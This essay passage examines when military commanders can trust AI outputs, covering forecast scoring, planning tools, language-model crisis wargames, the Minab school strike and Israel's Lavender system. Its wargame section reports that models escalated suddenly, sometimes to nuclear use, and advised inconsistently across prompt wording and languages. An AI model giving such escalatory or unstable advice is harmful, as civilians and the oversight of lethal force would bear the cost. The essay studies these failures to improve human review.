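Changing the display may therefore be more reliable. Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reasoned better with counts than with probabilities, so a screen could show "1 in 20 wrong" instead of "95 per cent". It could also use graded alarms, such as "caution" and "warning". People generally follow these more when the grade implies a higher likelihood. Cha and colleagues describe an experiment in which a skull marked hostile objects and a dove marked friendly ones, and the icons degraded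 as uncertainty rose. People identified objects better with degraded icons alone than when the display added probabilities.

A degraded icon is quick to read but cannot show the difference between 95 and 99 per cent. Graded alarms can show it if the force sets the boundary between grades at the probability a strike requires. Whoever sets that boundary would be making part of the commander's decision in advance, and a boundary suitable for open desert could be much too low for a town. Better graphics can also fail to help. Du and colleagues cite a simulated sonar study in which rings showing the likelihood of a target did not improve people's ability to find one.

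Soldiers' expectations will also affect how they read any display. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. When their instructions included a warning of a general threat, they reported more enemies, but they were not significantly better at spotting real ones and were slightly more likely to mistake friends or civilians for enemies. A soldier who has just heard such a warning may read "59 per cent" as higher than a soldier who has not would.

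Eichler and Thompson propose classes in statistics and psychology, and "application translators", soldiers with technical training who would explain the software to each unit and help fix it. They test neither idea. Unlike a class, translators could regularly compare the system's stated confidence with what its targets turned out to be, and warn the unit if labels marked 95 per cent were right only 80 per cent of the time. They would need independent evidence about those targets, which is often hardest to get for targets destroyed in a strike.

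## What can trust rest on when the output is a plan or a forecast?

A record of performance can support trust in forecasts, including many of the forecasts inside a plan, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that one plan was better than another. A unit can compare a label of "hostile, 95 per cent" with what the vehicle turned out to be, but it cannot check a plan for crossing a river in the same way, because the army crosses once and never learns how the other routes would have gone.

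### Pfaff's argument against reliability

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, has a right answer, and more data can help find it. A mystery, such as what an enemy commander intends, may have no answer that anyone could recognise as right. Pfaff accepts past performance as a basis for trust in software that solves puzzles. He rejects it for plans and judgments of intent, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on faulty reasoning.

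One successful battle is weak evidence that software chose the better plan. Suppose one plan has a 60 per cent chance of success and its rival 40 per cent, and a commander thinks his software is equally likely to have picked either. If the chosen plan succeeds, the probability that it was the better one rises only from 50 to 60 per cent.

Pfaff criticizes "computational reliabilism", a philosophical position that justifies belief in a system's output by four indicators: verification and validation, robustness, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. He objects that it treats reliability as a statistical property of outputs, that past performance is weak evidence about novel situations, and that an output can be true without being useful. The first objection is partly unfair because, by his own account, the experts also judge the process by assessing whether the assumptions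 behind the model's design are adequate.

### Can anyone measure fit?

Pfaff would ask instead how well the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures fits the situation it has to work in. He imagines a sensor network that spots armoured vehicles spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. Soldiers guess that the formation is a feint, or that it protects something valuable such as air defences. They set the software to look for radio signals and supply traffic that would support either guess, and revise their view as reports come in. Philosophers call this abduction, or reasoning from a surprising fact to its most plausible explanation.

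The arrangement fits well if it represents the battlefield accurately and intelligibly, produces plausible explanations, and corrects itself when events contradict them. Pfaff proposes 13 metrics for these criteria, some of which are much easier to measure than others.

The clearest one scores how well the system detects anomalies. It uses the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of flagged anomalies that are real and R is the share of real anomalies that the system flags. But this is a reliability measure for one part of the system, and it needs the checkable answers that mysteries lack. For "plausibility", people would score how well each rival explanation accounts for the evidence. Two staffs could score the same explanation differently, and Pfaff gives no weights or pass marks.

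Judging "output quality" raises the original problem again, because it depends partly on outcomes, which Pfaff has already said are a poor guide. He takes good decisions as clear evidence of good fit and lists eight criteria for a good decision. A staff can judge some of these in advance, such as whether the decision considered the relevant facts, but others depend on the outcome, such as whether the result matched the intention. Pfaff acknowledges that a full assessment is possible only after a decision has been carried out, and that the metrics capture fit only partially.

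He also wants systems to have "cognitive resonance", scored from 0 to 1 by how closely their recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. This could reward software for confirming what a commander already believes and penalise it for correctly forecasting that his plan will fail. Pfaff himself warns that judging software by its agreement with experience reinforces people's biases.

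In his view, the fit need only be better than the enemy's. *From Reliability to Fit*, his shorter essay, compares this to predators, which survive without catching everything they chase. But a predator usually loses little in a failed chase, while an army may lose a brigade in a failed river crossing, so the threshold C/(B + C) can be much higher for the army.

The metrics could still be useful. Staffs would rescore them in every decision cycle, and a decline might reveal that a system's output was becoming less suited to actual conditions before a defeat made that clear. Researchers could also test whether headquarters with higher scores do better in exercises, but Pfaff reports no such test.

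### Forecasts can be scored

His argument groups forecasts with plans, but forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. If software gives a 70 per cent chance that the enemy will counterattack within 48 hours, its users will know after 48 hours whether the enemy did. It takes many such cases to show whether the software's probabilities are reliable.

The usual measure is the Brier score,

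BS = (1/N) Σ (p_i − o_i)²,

where N is the number of forecasts, p_i is the probability given in forecast i, and o_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If events of some kind happen with probability q and a forecaster always says p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term is smallest when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by giving the true probability. The first term depends only on how unpredictable the events are, so scores can be compared only between forecasters who answered the same questions. A forecaster who says 70 per cent when the true rate is 60 per cent scores 0.25 on average, the same as one who always says 50 per cent.

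It takes many cases to expose such an error. Suppose testers want at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly faulting an accurate forecaster, and an 80 per cent chance of catching one whose 70 per cent forecasts come true only 60 per cent of the time. They need

n = [(1.96√(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84√(0.6 × 0.4))/(0.7 − 0.6)]²,

which is about 170 comparable cases.

| True rate when the forecast is 70% | Cases needed |
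|---|---|
| 65% | About 680 |
| 60% | About 170 |
| 50% | About 44 |

A brigade that received two such forecasts a week would need about 20 months to detect the ten-point error, and the enemy would probably have changed its habits by then. The brigade would detect gross overconfidence in about five months.

AI has quickly built a good record on ordinary questions about world events. In October 2025, the best language model on ForecastBench, a public test, had a Brier score of 0.101, somewhat worse than that of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). By July 2026, the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).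 On the forecasting site Metaculus, professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with people who made their forecasts in 2024, mostly working alone. The Metaculus results largely resolve this objection, because the professionals' forecasts there are current. Good Judgment's other objection, which matters more for war, is that many of the questions concern subjects with plenty of data, such as sports results and temperature records, rather than the unfamiliar situations that decision-makers ask about.

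Two findings support that worry. In *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, expert forecasters examined the reasoning of top AI agents and found that the agents failed mostly in judging leaders' incentives and whether leaders would carry out their stated plans. Intelligence officers make similar judgments about an enemy. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models made worse forecasts of processes that grow faster than linearly and may suddenly change course, such as epidemics. Wars can escalate in the same way, though the researchers did not test forecasts of wars.

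### Why plans are harder to score

A plan contains a conditional forecast, such as "if the brigade takes the northern bridge, it will be across by dawn." Choosing a plan requires at least two such forecasts, one for each option, and only one condition will come true. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when researchers tested AI in about 2025, it did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander in late 2026 that they expected AI to improve gradually and thought it was still worse than top superforecasters.

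Even a long record of plans can mislead, because commanders don't choose them at random. Suppose an army uses bold plans mostly in easy situations and cautious plans mostly in hard ones:

| | Bold plans that worked | Cautious plans that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Easy situations | 60 of 80 (75%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Hard situations | 5 of 20 (25%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| All situations | 65 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

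Cautious plans do better in both easy and hard situations, but bold plans look much better in the combined totals, so software that learned from those totals would give bad advice. An analyst could correct for this with a record of how hard each situation was, but no army has 200 comparable river crossings to study.

A simulation can show what would have happened under the rejected option. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) built a forecasting test on Freeciv, a strategy game where researchers can continue the same position with and without a change and compare the results. An army could do the same with a digital wargame, running each plan hundreds of times from the same start. This would show which plan works better in the simulator, and the result would be useful to the extent that the simulated enemy behaves like the real one.

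### Language models in crisis games and staff exercises

Researchers can also test some properties of advice, such as consistency, without knowing the right answer. Suppose a staff runs the same request 20 times, and the model recommends the northern bridge 14 times and the southern one 6 times. If only one bridge is the right choice, the model is right in at most 14 runs. A split may mean that the choice is close, which a commander would want to know. But if the recommendation changes when someone replaces "enemy" with "adversary", the model is responding to something that should not matter. Perfect consistency would not show that the advice was good, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

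Models from before 2025 did poorly. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes simulations that had models play eight countries through a 14-day crisis and choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarises other early studies, which found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China wargame, and that rewording a prompt or running it again changed their decisions.

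The concern remains with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another and against copies of themselves, over more than 300 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention that it did not have to follow. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* reports that the models' behaviour fitted several classic theories of strategy, but that the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them. It also cites work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The facts of a crisis are the same in either language, so these models' advice was inconsistent, whichever answer is better.

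These games provide limited evidence about staff work. A model that plays a national leader in a fictional crisis may behave differently when it drafts options for a real headquarters. Commercial models may also differ from military versions, although *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, describes it as plausible that their biases would persist after retraining. Because nobody knows how the simulated crisis should have been handled, a difference between a model's choices and those of human experts is only a reason to investigate further.

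Two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 came closer to real planning. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a team that used Donovan, a planning tool running on GPT-4o. Its first recommendation looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team built on it and noticed the flaw only after thirty minutes, and even then one member said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. A list of the resources the plan required might have helped them, but a record of Donovan's earlier plans would not have helped much.

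In the other exercise, students wrote policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation. Neither the students nor the software considered Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason abductively, because its design inhibits novel recommendations.

That conclusion goes much too far. The students missed Taiwan as well, and GPT-4o was already an old model when the article appeared. In 2026, as Alexander recounts, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, after forecasters that summer had put the chance of this happening within the year at 5 per cent. AI can evidently produce new ideas. But a staff cannot check a new plan line by line, as mathematicians can check a proof, so a commander cannot use the achievement to decide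 which of the software's new ideas to trust.

### What a planner can disclose

If a record cannot show that a plan is the best one, the software can at least disclose what the plan depends on. For the river crossing, four kinds of disclosure would help:

| Disclosure | Example | What the staff can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | The enemy reserve needs at least six hours to reach the river | Ask intelligence officers whether they agree |
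| Sources | The bridge's weight limit comes from a survey made in 2019 | Send an engineer to inspect it |
| Rejected alternatives | The southern bridge is safer but four hours slower | Decide whether four hours are worth the extra risk |
| Conditions that would change the advice | If the river rises by 40 cm, use the southern bridge | Have someone watch the water level |

The first and last rows divide an uncheckable plan into parts that people can check. Over a year of exercises and operations, a planning system might generate thousands of assumptions about travel times, enemy movements and bridges. The staff could find out how many were correct and calculate the system's Brier score for each type of assumption. Pfaff's distinction between puzzles and mysteries therefore applies better to the parts of a plan than to the whole, since most plans contain many puzzles.

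This kind of disclosure also avoids some of the problems with written reasoning, which often misstates how a model reached its answer. If the bridge cannot carry a tank, the plan fails, whether or not the weight limit influenced the model. Rejected alternatives need more care, because software could list only weak ones. A staff can guard against this by writing down its own options first, which would also have helped the team that built on Donovan's flawed plan. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend thinking about a problem before putting it to the software.

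Some assumptions are built into the mathematics. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, give an example from their own research on mission planning, where their methods often assume that small changes in conditions cause small changes in results. That assumption would fail if, for example, rain slowed a column gradually for hours, then flooded a ford and stopped it. An officer who knows that the software assumes gradual change can ask about the ford. Lindelauf and Meerveld warn that companies may keep such details secret for commercial reasons, and suggest contracts that would open the software to trusted government partners.

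A list of assumptions leaves out whatever neither the staff nor the software has thought of, as the students' silence on Taiwan shows. Checking the assumptions also can't settle whether four hours are worth the extra risk. That depends on how the commander values time and lives, and a different commander could reasonably choose the other bridge.

### Plans that a commander cannot follow

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) argue that the best plans may be ones a commander cannot understand. In 1863 General Grant cut his army loose from its supply lines and marched between two enemy forces to attack Vicksburg. General Sherman expected disaster, but the plan worked. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that proved decisive, though experts first took it for a mistake. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to produce plans like these, and think a commander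 who insists on an explanation will either reject them or accept a comforting story instead of a true explanation.

The examples are weaker evidence than they seem. People remember Vicksburg because Grant won, while many other generals who ignored their supply lines are remembered as fools or forgotten. Pfaff suggests that Grant may have been gambling under political pressure. Sherman also knew Grant's earlier campaigns when he went along with him. Go is a puzzle in Pfaff's sense, with fixed rules, and AlphaGo's odd move deserved respect because the program had won many games under those rules. A planner for a real war has no such record.

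Hill and Blair propose agreement between AI systems as a substitute for explanation. Several independently built systems would work on the same problem, and a plan would reach the commander only if they agreed. If they disagreed, people would scrutinize the results. Hill and Blair compare this to artillery crews, who fire only when two separate calculations match.

How well this works depends on the systems' independence. Imagine 100 plans that look wrong to an experienced commander, of which 10 are brilliant and 90 are flawed. Each checking system endorses 80 per cent of the brilliant plans and 20 per cent of the flawed ones:

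| Independent systems that must agree | Brilliant plans that pass | Flawed plans that pass | Share of passing plans that are brilliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| One | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Three | About 5 | About 1 | 88% |

Three independent checks turn a poor bet into a good one, but they also reject half the brilliant plans. If the three systems learned from the same data and always make the same mistakes, they are no better than one, and the share stays at 31 per cent. The method is also least useful for the plans that motivate it. The other systems might also be unable to assess a plan as strange as Grant's, which would then go for review to people who, by assumption, cannot understand it.

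An army could instead build a record for the planner as a whole by having it compete with human staffs in exercises where both sides try to win. Showing that it wins 60 per cent of the time rather than half would take about 190 exercises, by the same kind of calculation as for forecasts. That is a lot to run in the field, but not in a simulator. Such a record would give a commander a reason to consider a plan he found baffling, at least against enemies like those in the exercises.

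He could still ask for the disclosures in the earlier table, because a plan's requirements can be clear even when the plan as a whole is baffling. Software that proposed Grant's march could have specified how many days the army would have to feed itself from the countryside. Sherman might still have thought the plan reckless, but he could have sent scouts to count the farms.

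## What changes when the decision can kill?

A missile strike on the wrong building cannot be undone, whereas Sherman could have urged Grant to turn back if his scouts had found too few farms. It is also harder to build a performance record for decisions that can kill, because a force often learns late, or never, whether it struck the right target. Explanations are harder to use because reviewers have little time to read them and may not have permission to see the sources. The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 involved several of these problems, although AI's role in it is still disputed.

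### When to check first

The threshold C/(B + C) compares acting on a system's answer with doing nothing. A commander can often check the target first, and the check is worth more when an error would do more harm. Suppose a system is right 99.9 per cent of the time and a wrong strike does 999 times as much harm as a correct one does good, so that striking on its word alone only breaks even. If a check catches 80 per cent of the wrong targets and rejects no right ones, the harm it prevents per strike is, on average,

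0.001 × 0.8 × 999B ≈ 0.8B.

The commander should therefore check unless the delay would reduce the strike's benefit by more than about 80 per cent. If a launcher is about to fire, waiting could eliminate the benefit. If the target is a naval base that has been in the same place for decades, waiting a day usually reduces the benefit only a little, though it may reduce it more at the start of a war, when surprise matters.

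The more reliable a system is, the less a check is worth. If the system is right 99.99 per cent of the time, the same check is worth only about 0.08B, so a defender of the performance view can say that such reliability would justify skipping many checks. But the commander would have to know that the 99.99 per cent figure held for the target in front of him, and lethal use makes that hard to find out.

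### Accurate strikes on the wrong building

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, killing mostly children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and other counts are higher.

The Minab strike would be a success in a record of how often missiles hit their aim points, because the missiles apparently went where the planners had aimed them. The UN mission concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact", according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, explains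 that a fence had separated the building from the base by 2016, but that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it as military.

The usual review after a strike may not correct such a record. US analysts assess battle damage in three stages, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. The first two stages took less than a week and indicated that the US had hit the school. But Cohen's sources said leaders had not ordered the third by early July, and called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

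The military therefore learned of the error quickly. But Cohen's sources said that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

Most wrong strikes get far less attention than Minab. If 20 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target and investigators discover only 5 of those errors, the record will show 99.5 per cent success instead of the true 98 per cent. The undiscovered errors are likely to be in places few journalists or investigators can reach, so the record will be least accurate there.

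### How much can a reviewer read?

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The time that people would need to review 1,000 recommendations depends on how long they spend on each:

| Time for each recommendation | Total for 1,000 | Reviewers needed for one eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 21 |

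Careful review of 1,000 targets in a day is mostly a question of staffing. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander's deputy each needed ten minutes per target, the review would take 500 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. That is feasible for a large military headquarters, at least for one round of review.

The Pentagon had cut its teams for limiting civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. In an eight-hour shift, ten people could have spent almost five minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person could have spent about 29 seconds on each. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

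A reviewer who has 20 seconds and reads four words a second can read about 80 words. That is too few for a planner's reasoning but enough for a note such as "Listed as naval base; last compared with satellite pictures in 2013". The note would show that the listing may be out of date, but somebody would still have to find and study a recent picture. With so little time, explanations protect civilians only if the reviewer can take a doubtful target off the list until someone has checked it.

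Reviewers could also divide their time unequally. If they spent ten minutes on each of the 100 targets with the oldest records or the nearest civilians, and 20 seconds on each of the other 900, they would need about 22 hours, or one shift for three people. This would work only if the software picked the right 100. Sorting by the date of the last check is simple enough that people could verify it themselves.

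Even a clear warning that people have time to read may not stop them. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency". If this is true, disclosing the data's age did not stop the commanders from going ahead. A stricter design would block any target with an old record until a named officer overrode the block, so that someone would have to answer for the decision.

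### Secret sources and watching enemies

Military software may also have to hide part of its evidence from the people who use it. If an informant has reported that a building is a command post, the operator's screen might show only "reliable source". The operator then can't tell whether a second record that seems to support the first came from the same informant. The software could show how old each report is and how many independent sources there are without naming them, but the operator would still have to trust whoever counted the sources.

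Separate databases can have the same effect as secrecy. According to Bloomberg reporting described by Torpey, an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. An explanation based on the main database could have accurately shown all the software's records on the site and still left out the analyst's note.

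Disclosure can also help an adversary. If an enemy learned that the software ranked sites with playground markings lower, he could paint some on a barracks. This is a reason to keep the details from the public rather than from the operator, but details shown to 100,000 Maven users may soon leak. Disclosing the date of a record or the result of a test carries less risk than disclosing the features the software looks for.

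### What part did AI play at Minab?

Several facts about AI's role are fairly well established. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, the language model that works with Maven, helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The false label on the school came from an old intelligence record, so no AI model had to generate it.

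The claim that people relied too much on AI has weaker support. According to Torpey, officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They also said that some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

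If the officials are right, the users overtrusted Maven in an unusual way. They believed it did a job it did not do, rather than overestimating how often it did its actual job well. A record of accurate rankings would not have corrected that belief and might even have encouraged it. A list of what the software had and had not checked would have been more useful.

An earlier account blamed people and largely cleared AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and others familiar with the campaign said the compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades. Analysts missed the school or failed to add it to the database, although it appeared in public information. Albergotti thinks AI probably would not have made this mistake, because software can compare far more pictures and documents than people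 can.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Analysts may have left the error in the database, and Maven may then have moved the school up the list and made it look as if someone had checked it. Just Security raises this possibility but notes that officials had called an AI error unlikely. Outdated data can also lead to deadly strikes without AI. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an old map.

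The reports of overreliance are harder to reconcile with the reports of ignored warnings, because users who saw alerts about old intelligence had little reason to assume that the records were current. But the alerts may have appeared in a different program from the one that ranked the targets, or senior commanders may have dismissed them before other staff used the list. The Pentagon could settle this by releasing a log of what each reviewer saw on the school's record and for how long.

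The Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, when retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. He is probably right, but that person may still have relied too much on the system. People also confirmed some of the engagements in which Patriot misidentified its targets in 2003.

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, which supports Albergotti's view that software can reduce this kind of error. But users now also have better grounds for the expectation that some reportedly had in February, and they could become careless about whatever the new functions miss.

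### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's two best-known targeting systems in Gaza are the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups.

The dispute over 20-second reviews began with Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. Unnamed intelligence officers told Abraham they often spent about 20 seconds on a target that Lavender had marked, mainly to make sure the person was male. They also said the army had checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then approved its wide use. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

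Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect", citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted under its rules of engagement. This is possible. But even if commanders deliberately set the confidence level required to mark someone, reviewers could still have hurried, because they decide how closely to look at each name.

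A 20-second check can be a reasonable safeguard if an analyst has already spent hours on the file, but it is hardly one if it is the whole human review. The military's account implies that analysts had done that earlier work, while Abraham's sources described something close to 20 seconds being the whole review. Neither side has published records of review times, so outsiders can't tell how common such short reviews were.

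If Abraham's account of the sample is accurate, the Israeli army used a performance record to justify less checking. A few hundred cases are enough to estimate a rate near 90 per cent fairly well. But at that rate about 100 of every 1,000 people marked are misidentified, and by the threshold C/(B + C), a strike based on Lavender's output alone makes sense only if the harm of killing the wrong person is less than nine times the benefit of killing the right one. The figure also measured whether people were linked to Hamas, which ran Gaza's police and civil administration as well as its armed wing, so a system could identify such links perfectly and still mark people whom an army may not lawfully attack.

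### The duty to verify a target

The law of war does not specify how reliable a targeting system must be. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is not civilian. The US has not joined the protocol, but Just Security treats this duty as customary law, which binds all states. If attackers are in doubt about a building that normally has a civilian use, such as a school, they must presume it is civilian.

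How much a force can feasibly do to verify a target depends on time, resources and conditions. A crew under fire can do less than a staff with a week to plan. Just Security argues that the Minab strike is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify targets, because the school stood in a fixed place that US forces could observe and its conversion was visible in commercial satellite images. According to Torpey, the UN mission concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

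A good performance record cannot meet this duty alone, because it covers past cases, not the building the force is about to attack. But it can help commanders decide which checks to make. Albergotti describes software that compares satellite pictures pixel by pixel for changes. Reviewers normally asked for it only after they noticed something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. If tests showed that the software reliably spots new walls and entrances, a commander would have good reason to run it on every fixed target. Fast, reliable software could therefore make the duty more demanding, since an army can hardly call a check infeasible if it takes seconds.

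An explanation can help by showing what nobody has verified. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had in recent years adopted several safeguards, including using multiple intelligence sources and confirming that a target is lawful before approving it. A lawyer would see that the first safeguard was missing if the screen showed only one source, with an old date, but would have no basis for objecting if it showed only the conclusion "naval base". Just Security similarly says that legal review of the same stale data would not have exposed the error at Minab.

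Warnings also change who is to blame. Just Security doubted that the strike would meet the threshold for a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. It thought a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law was more realistic, since negligence can be enough. The UN mission, however, found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime, because it had acted recklessly while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The finding is not binding, but an officer who has dismissed a warning will find it harder to plead an honest mistake. A force that worries more about blame than about errors therefore has a reason to want software that shows fewer warnings.

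### What different people need

Evidence that justifies an operator's trust may be useless to a lawyer or a citizen. Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, expects that engineers will define trustworthiness by formal testing and resistance to tampering, operators by how easy a system is to use and how robust it is in the field, and lawyers and political officials by explainability and human control. Plummer, a former US Army officer, wants the operators' definition to prevail and proposes that no AI system go into production until operators have assessed whether they trust it.

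Some of the questions he wants them to ask are good, such as whether the system works with poor communications and whether it fails gracefully. But an assessment that measured only trust would have missed the problem officials described at Central Command, where some users reportedly trusted Maven too much. A better assessment would also give operators some targets with outdated records and count how many of those records they caught.

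An operator has to judge one answer, so he needs its sources, their dates and a confidence figure that has matched past results. A commander also has to decide whether to act on the answer, so he needs to know the system's record on that kind of target in that theatre and which checks his staff skipped. Because he is responsible for the decision, he should be able to see when a subordinate has overridden a warning.

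A lawyer needs a record of who checked the target, when they checked it, and what they checked it against. An overlay showing which pixels influenced a classifier helps her little unless it shows a doubt that someone should have followed up. She must also be able to reconstruct the decision months later, when the software may have changed, so the force must keep the version it used and the data it held that day.

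The public can't see the target list or the screen, so its trust is largely moral trust that the armed force tries to spare civilians and admits its mistakes. The Associated Press (2026) reported that there was no final accounting more than 120 days after Minab, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck. Some secrecy protects sources, but an unclassified account could explain, without naming an informant, how an old record reached a strike list. Two dozen Democratic senators asked for such an account, according to Cohen. Without one, people outside the military can't tell whether to blame Maven, its users or the commanders who set the pace.

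### What British, US and NATO rules require

Under British, US and NATO rules, military AI should be reliable and, to some degree, transparent. Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 publication on dependable AI, which *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?* summarises. The main US rule on human judgment is Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023. NATO adopted its principles for responsible use of AI in 2021.

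| | Testing | Explainability | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Assessment throughout a system's life | Operators should be able to comprehend and predict what the system does | Qualified staff who know the system's limits; "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, under a 2022 policy |
| United States | Realistic tests, including against enemies who adapt | Controls that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
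| NATO | Testing within well-defined uses, throughout a system's life | Systems that are "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Clear human responsibility, and the ability to switch a system off |

None of these rules sets a minimum reliability or review time. Words such as "appropriate" let a force adapt to circumstances, since drone defence and a strike in a city need different amounts of human judgment. But such wording also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds has exercised some judgment, and the directive does not specify how much is enough.

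The US directive governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it mostly doesn't cover software such as Maven, which recommends targets to people. But if people approve a recommendation without properly checking it, the result can be the same as if the software had chosen the target autonomously. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

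Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a wider agreement, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use military AI systems or approve their use, partly to reduce automation bias, as Kahn and colleagues note. Training might have corrected the belief that Maven flagged stale records, but it would not have given Central Command's remaining specialist in civilian harm more than 29 seconds per target.

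In 2026 the US put more emphasis on speed. The Pentagon's AI strategy, released in January, created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, and directed the department to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of release, according to Kane and Chaudhry. A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June called for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also made assurance, which includes reliability and control, one of its four pillars, but did not assign the work to any office or direct money to it.

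Thirty days is enough time to run thousands of automated trials, but much less likely to be enough to collect realistic cases, establish the right answers and watch how tired officers use the model. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators will learn to distrust and bypass models whose failures nobody has mapped. Some may instead trust them too readily. Torpey recounts a case in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely reported a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran.
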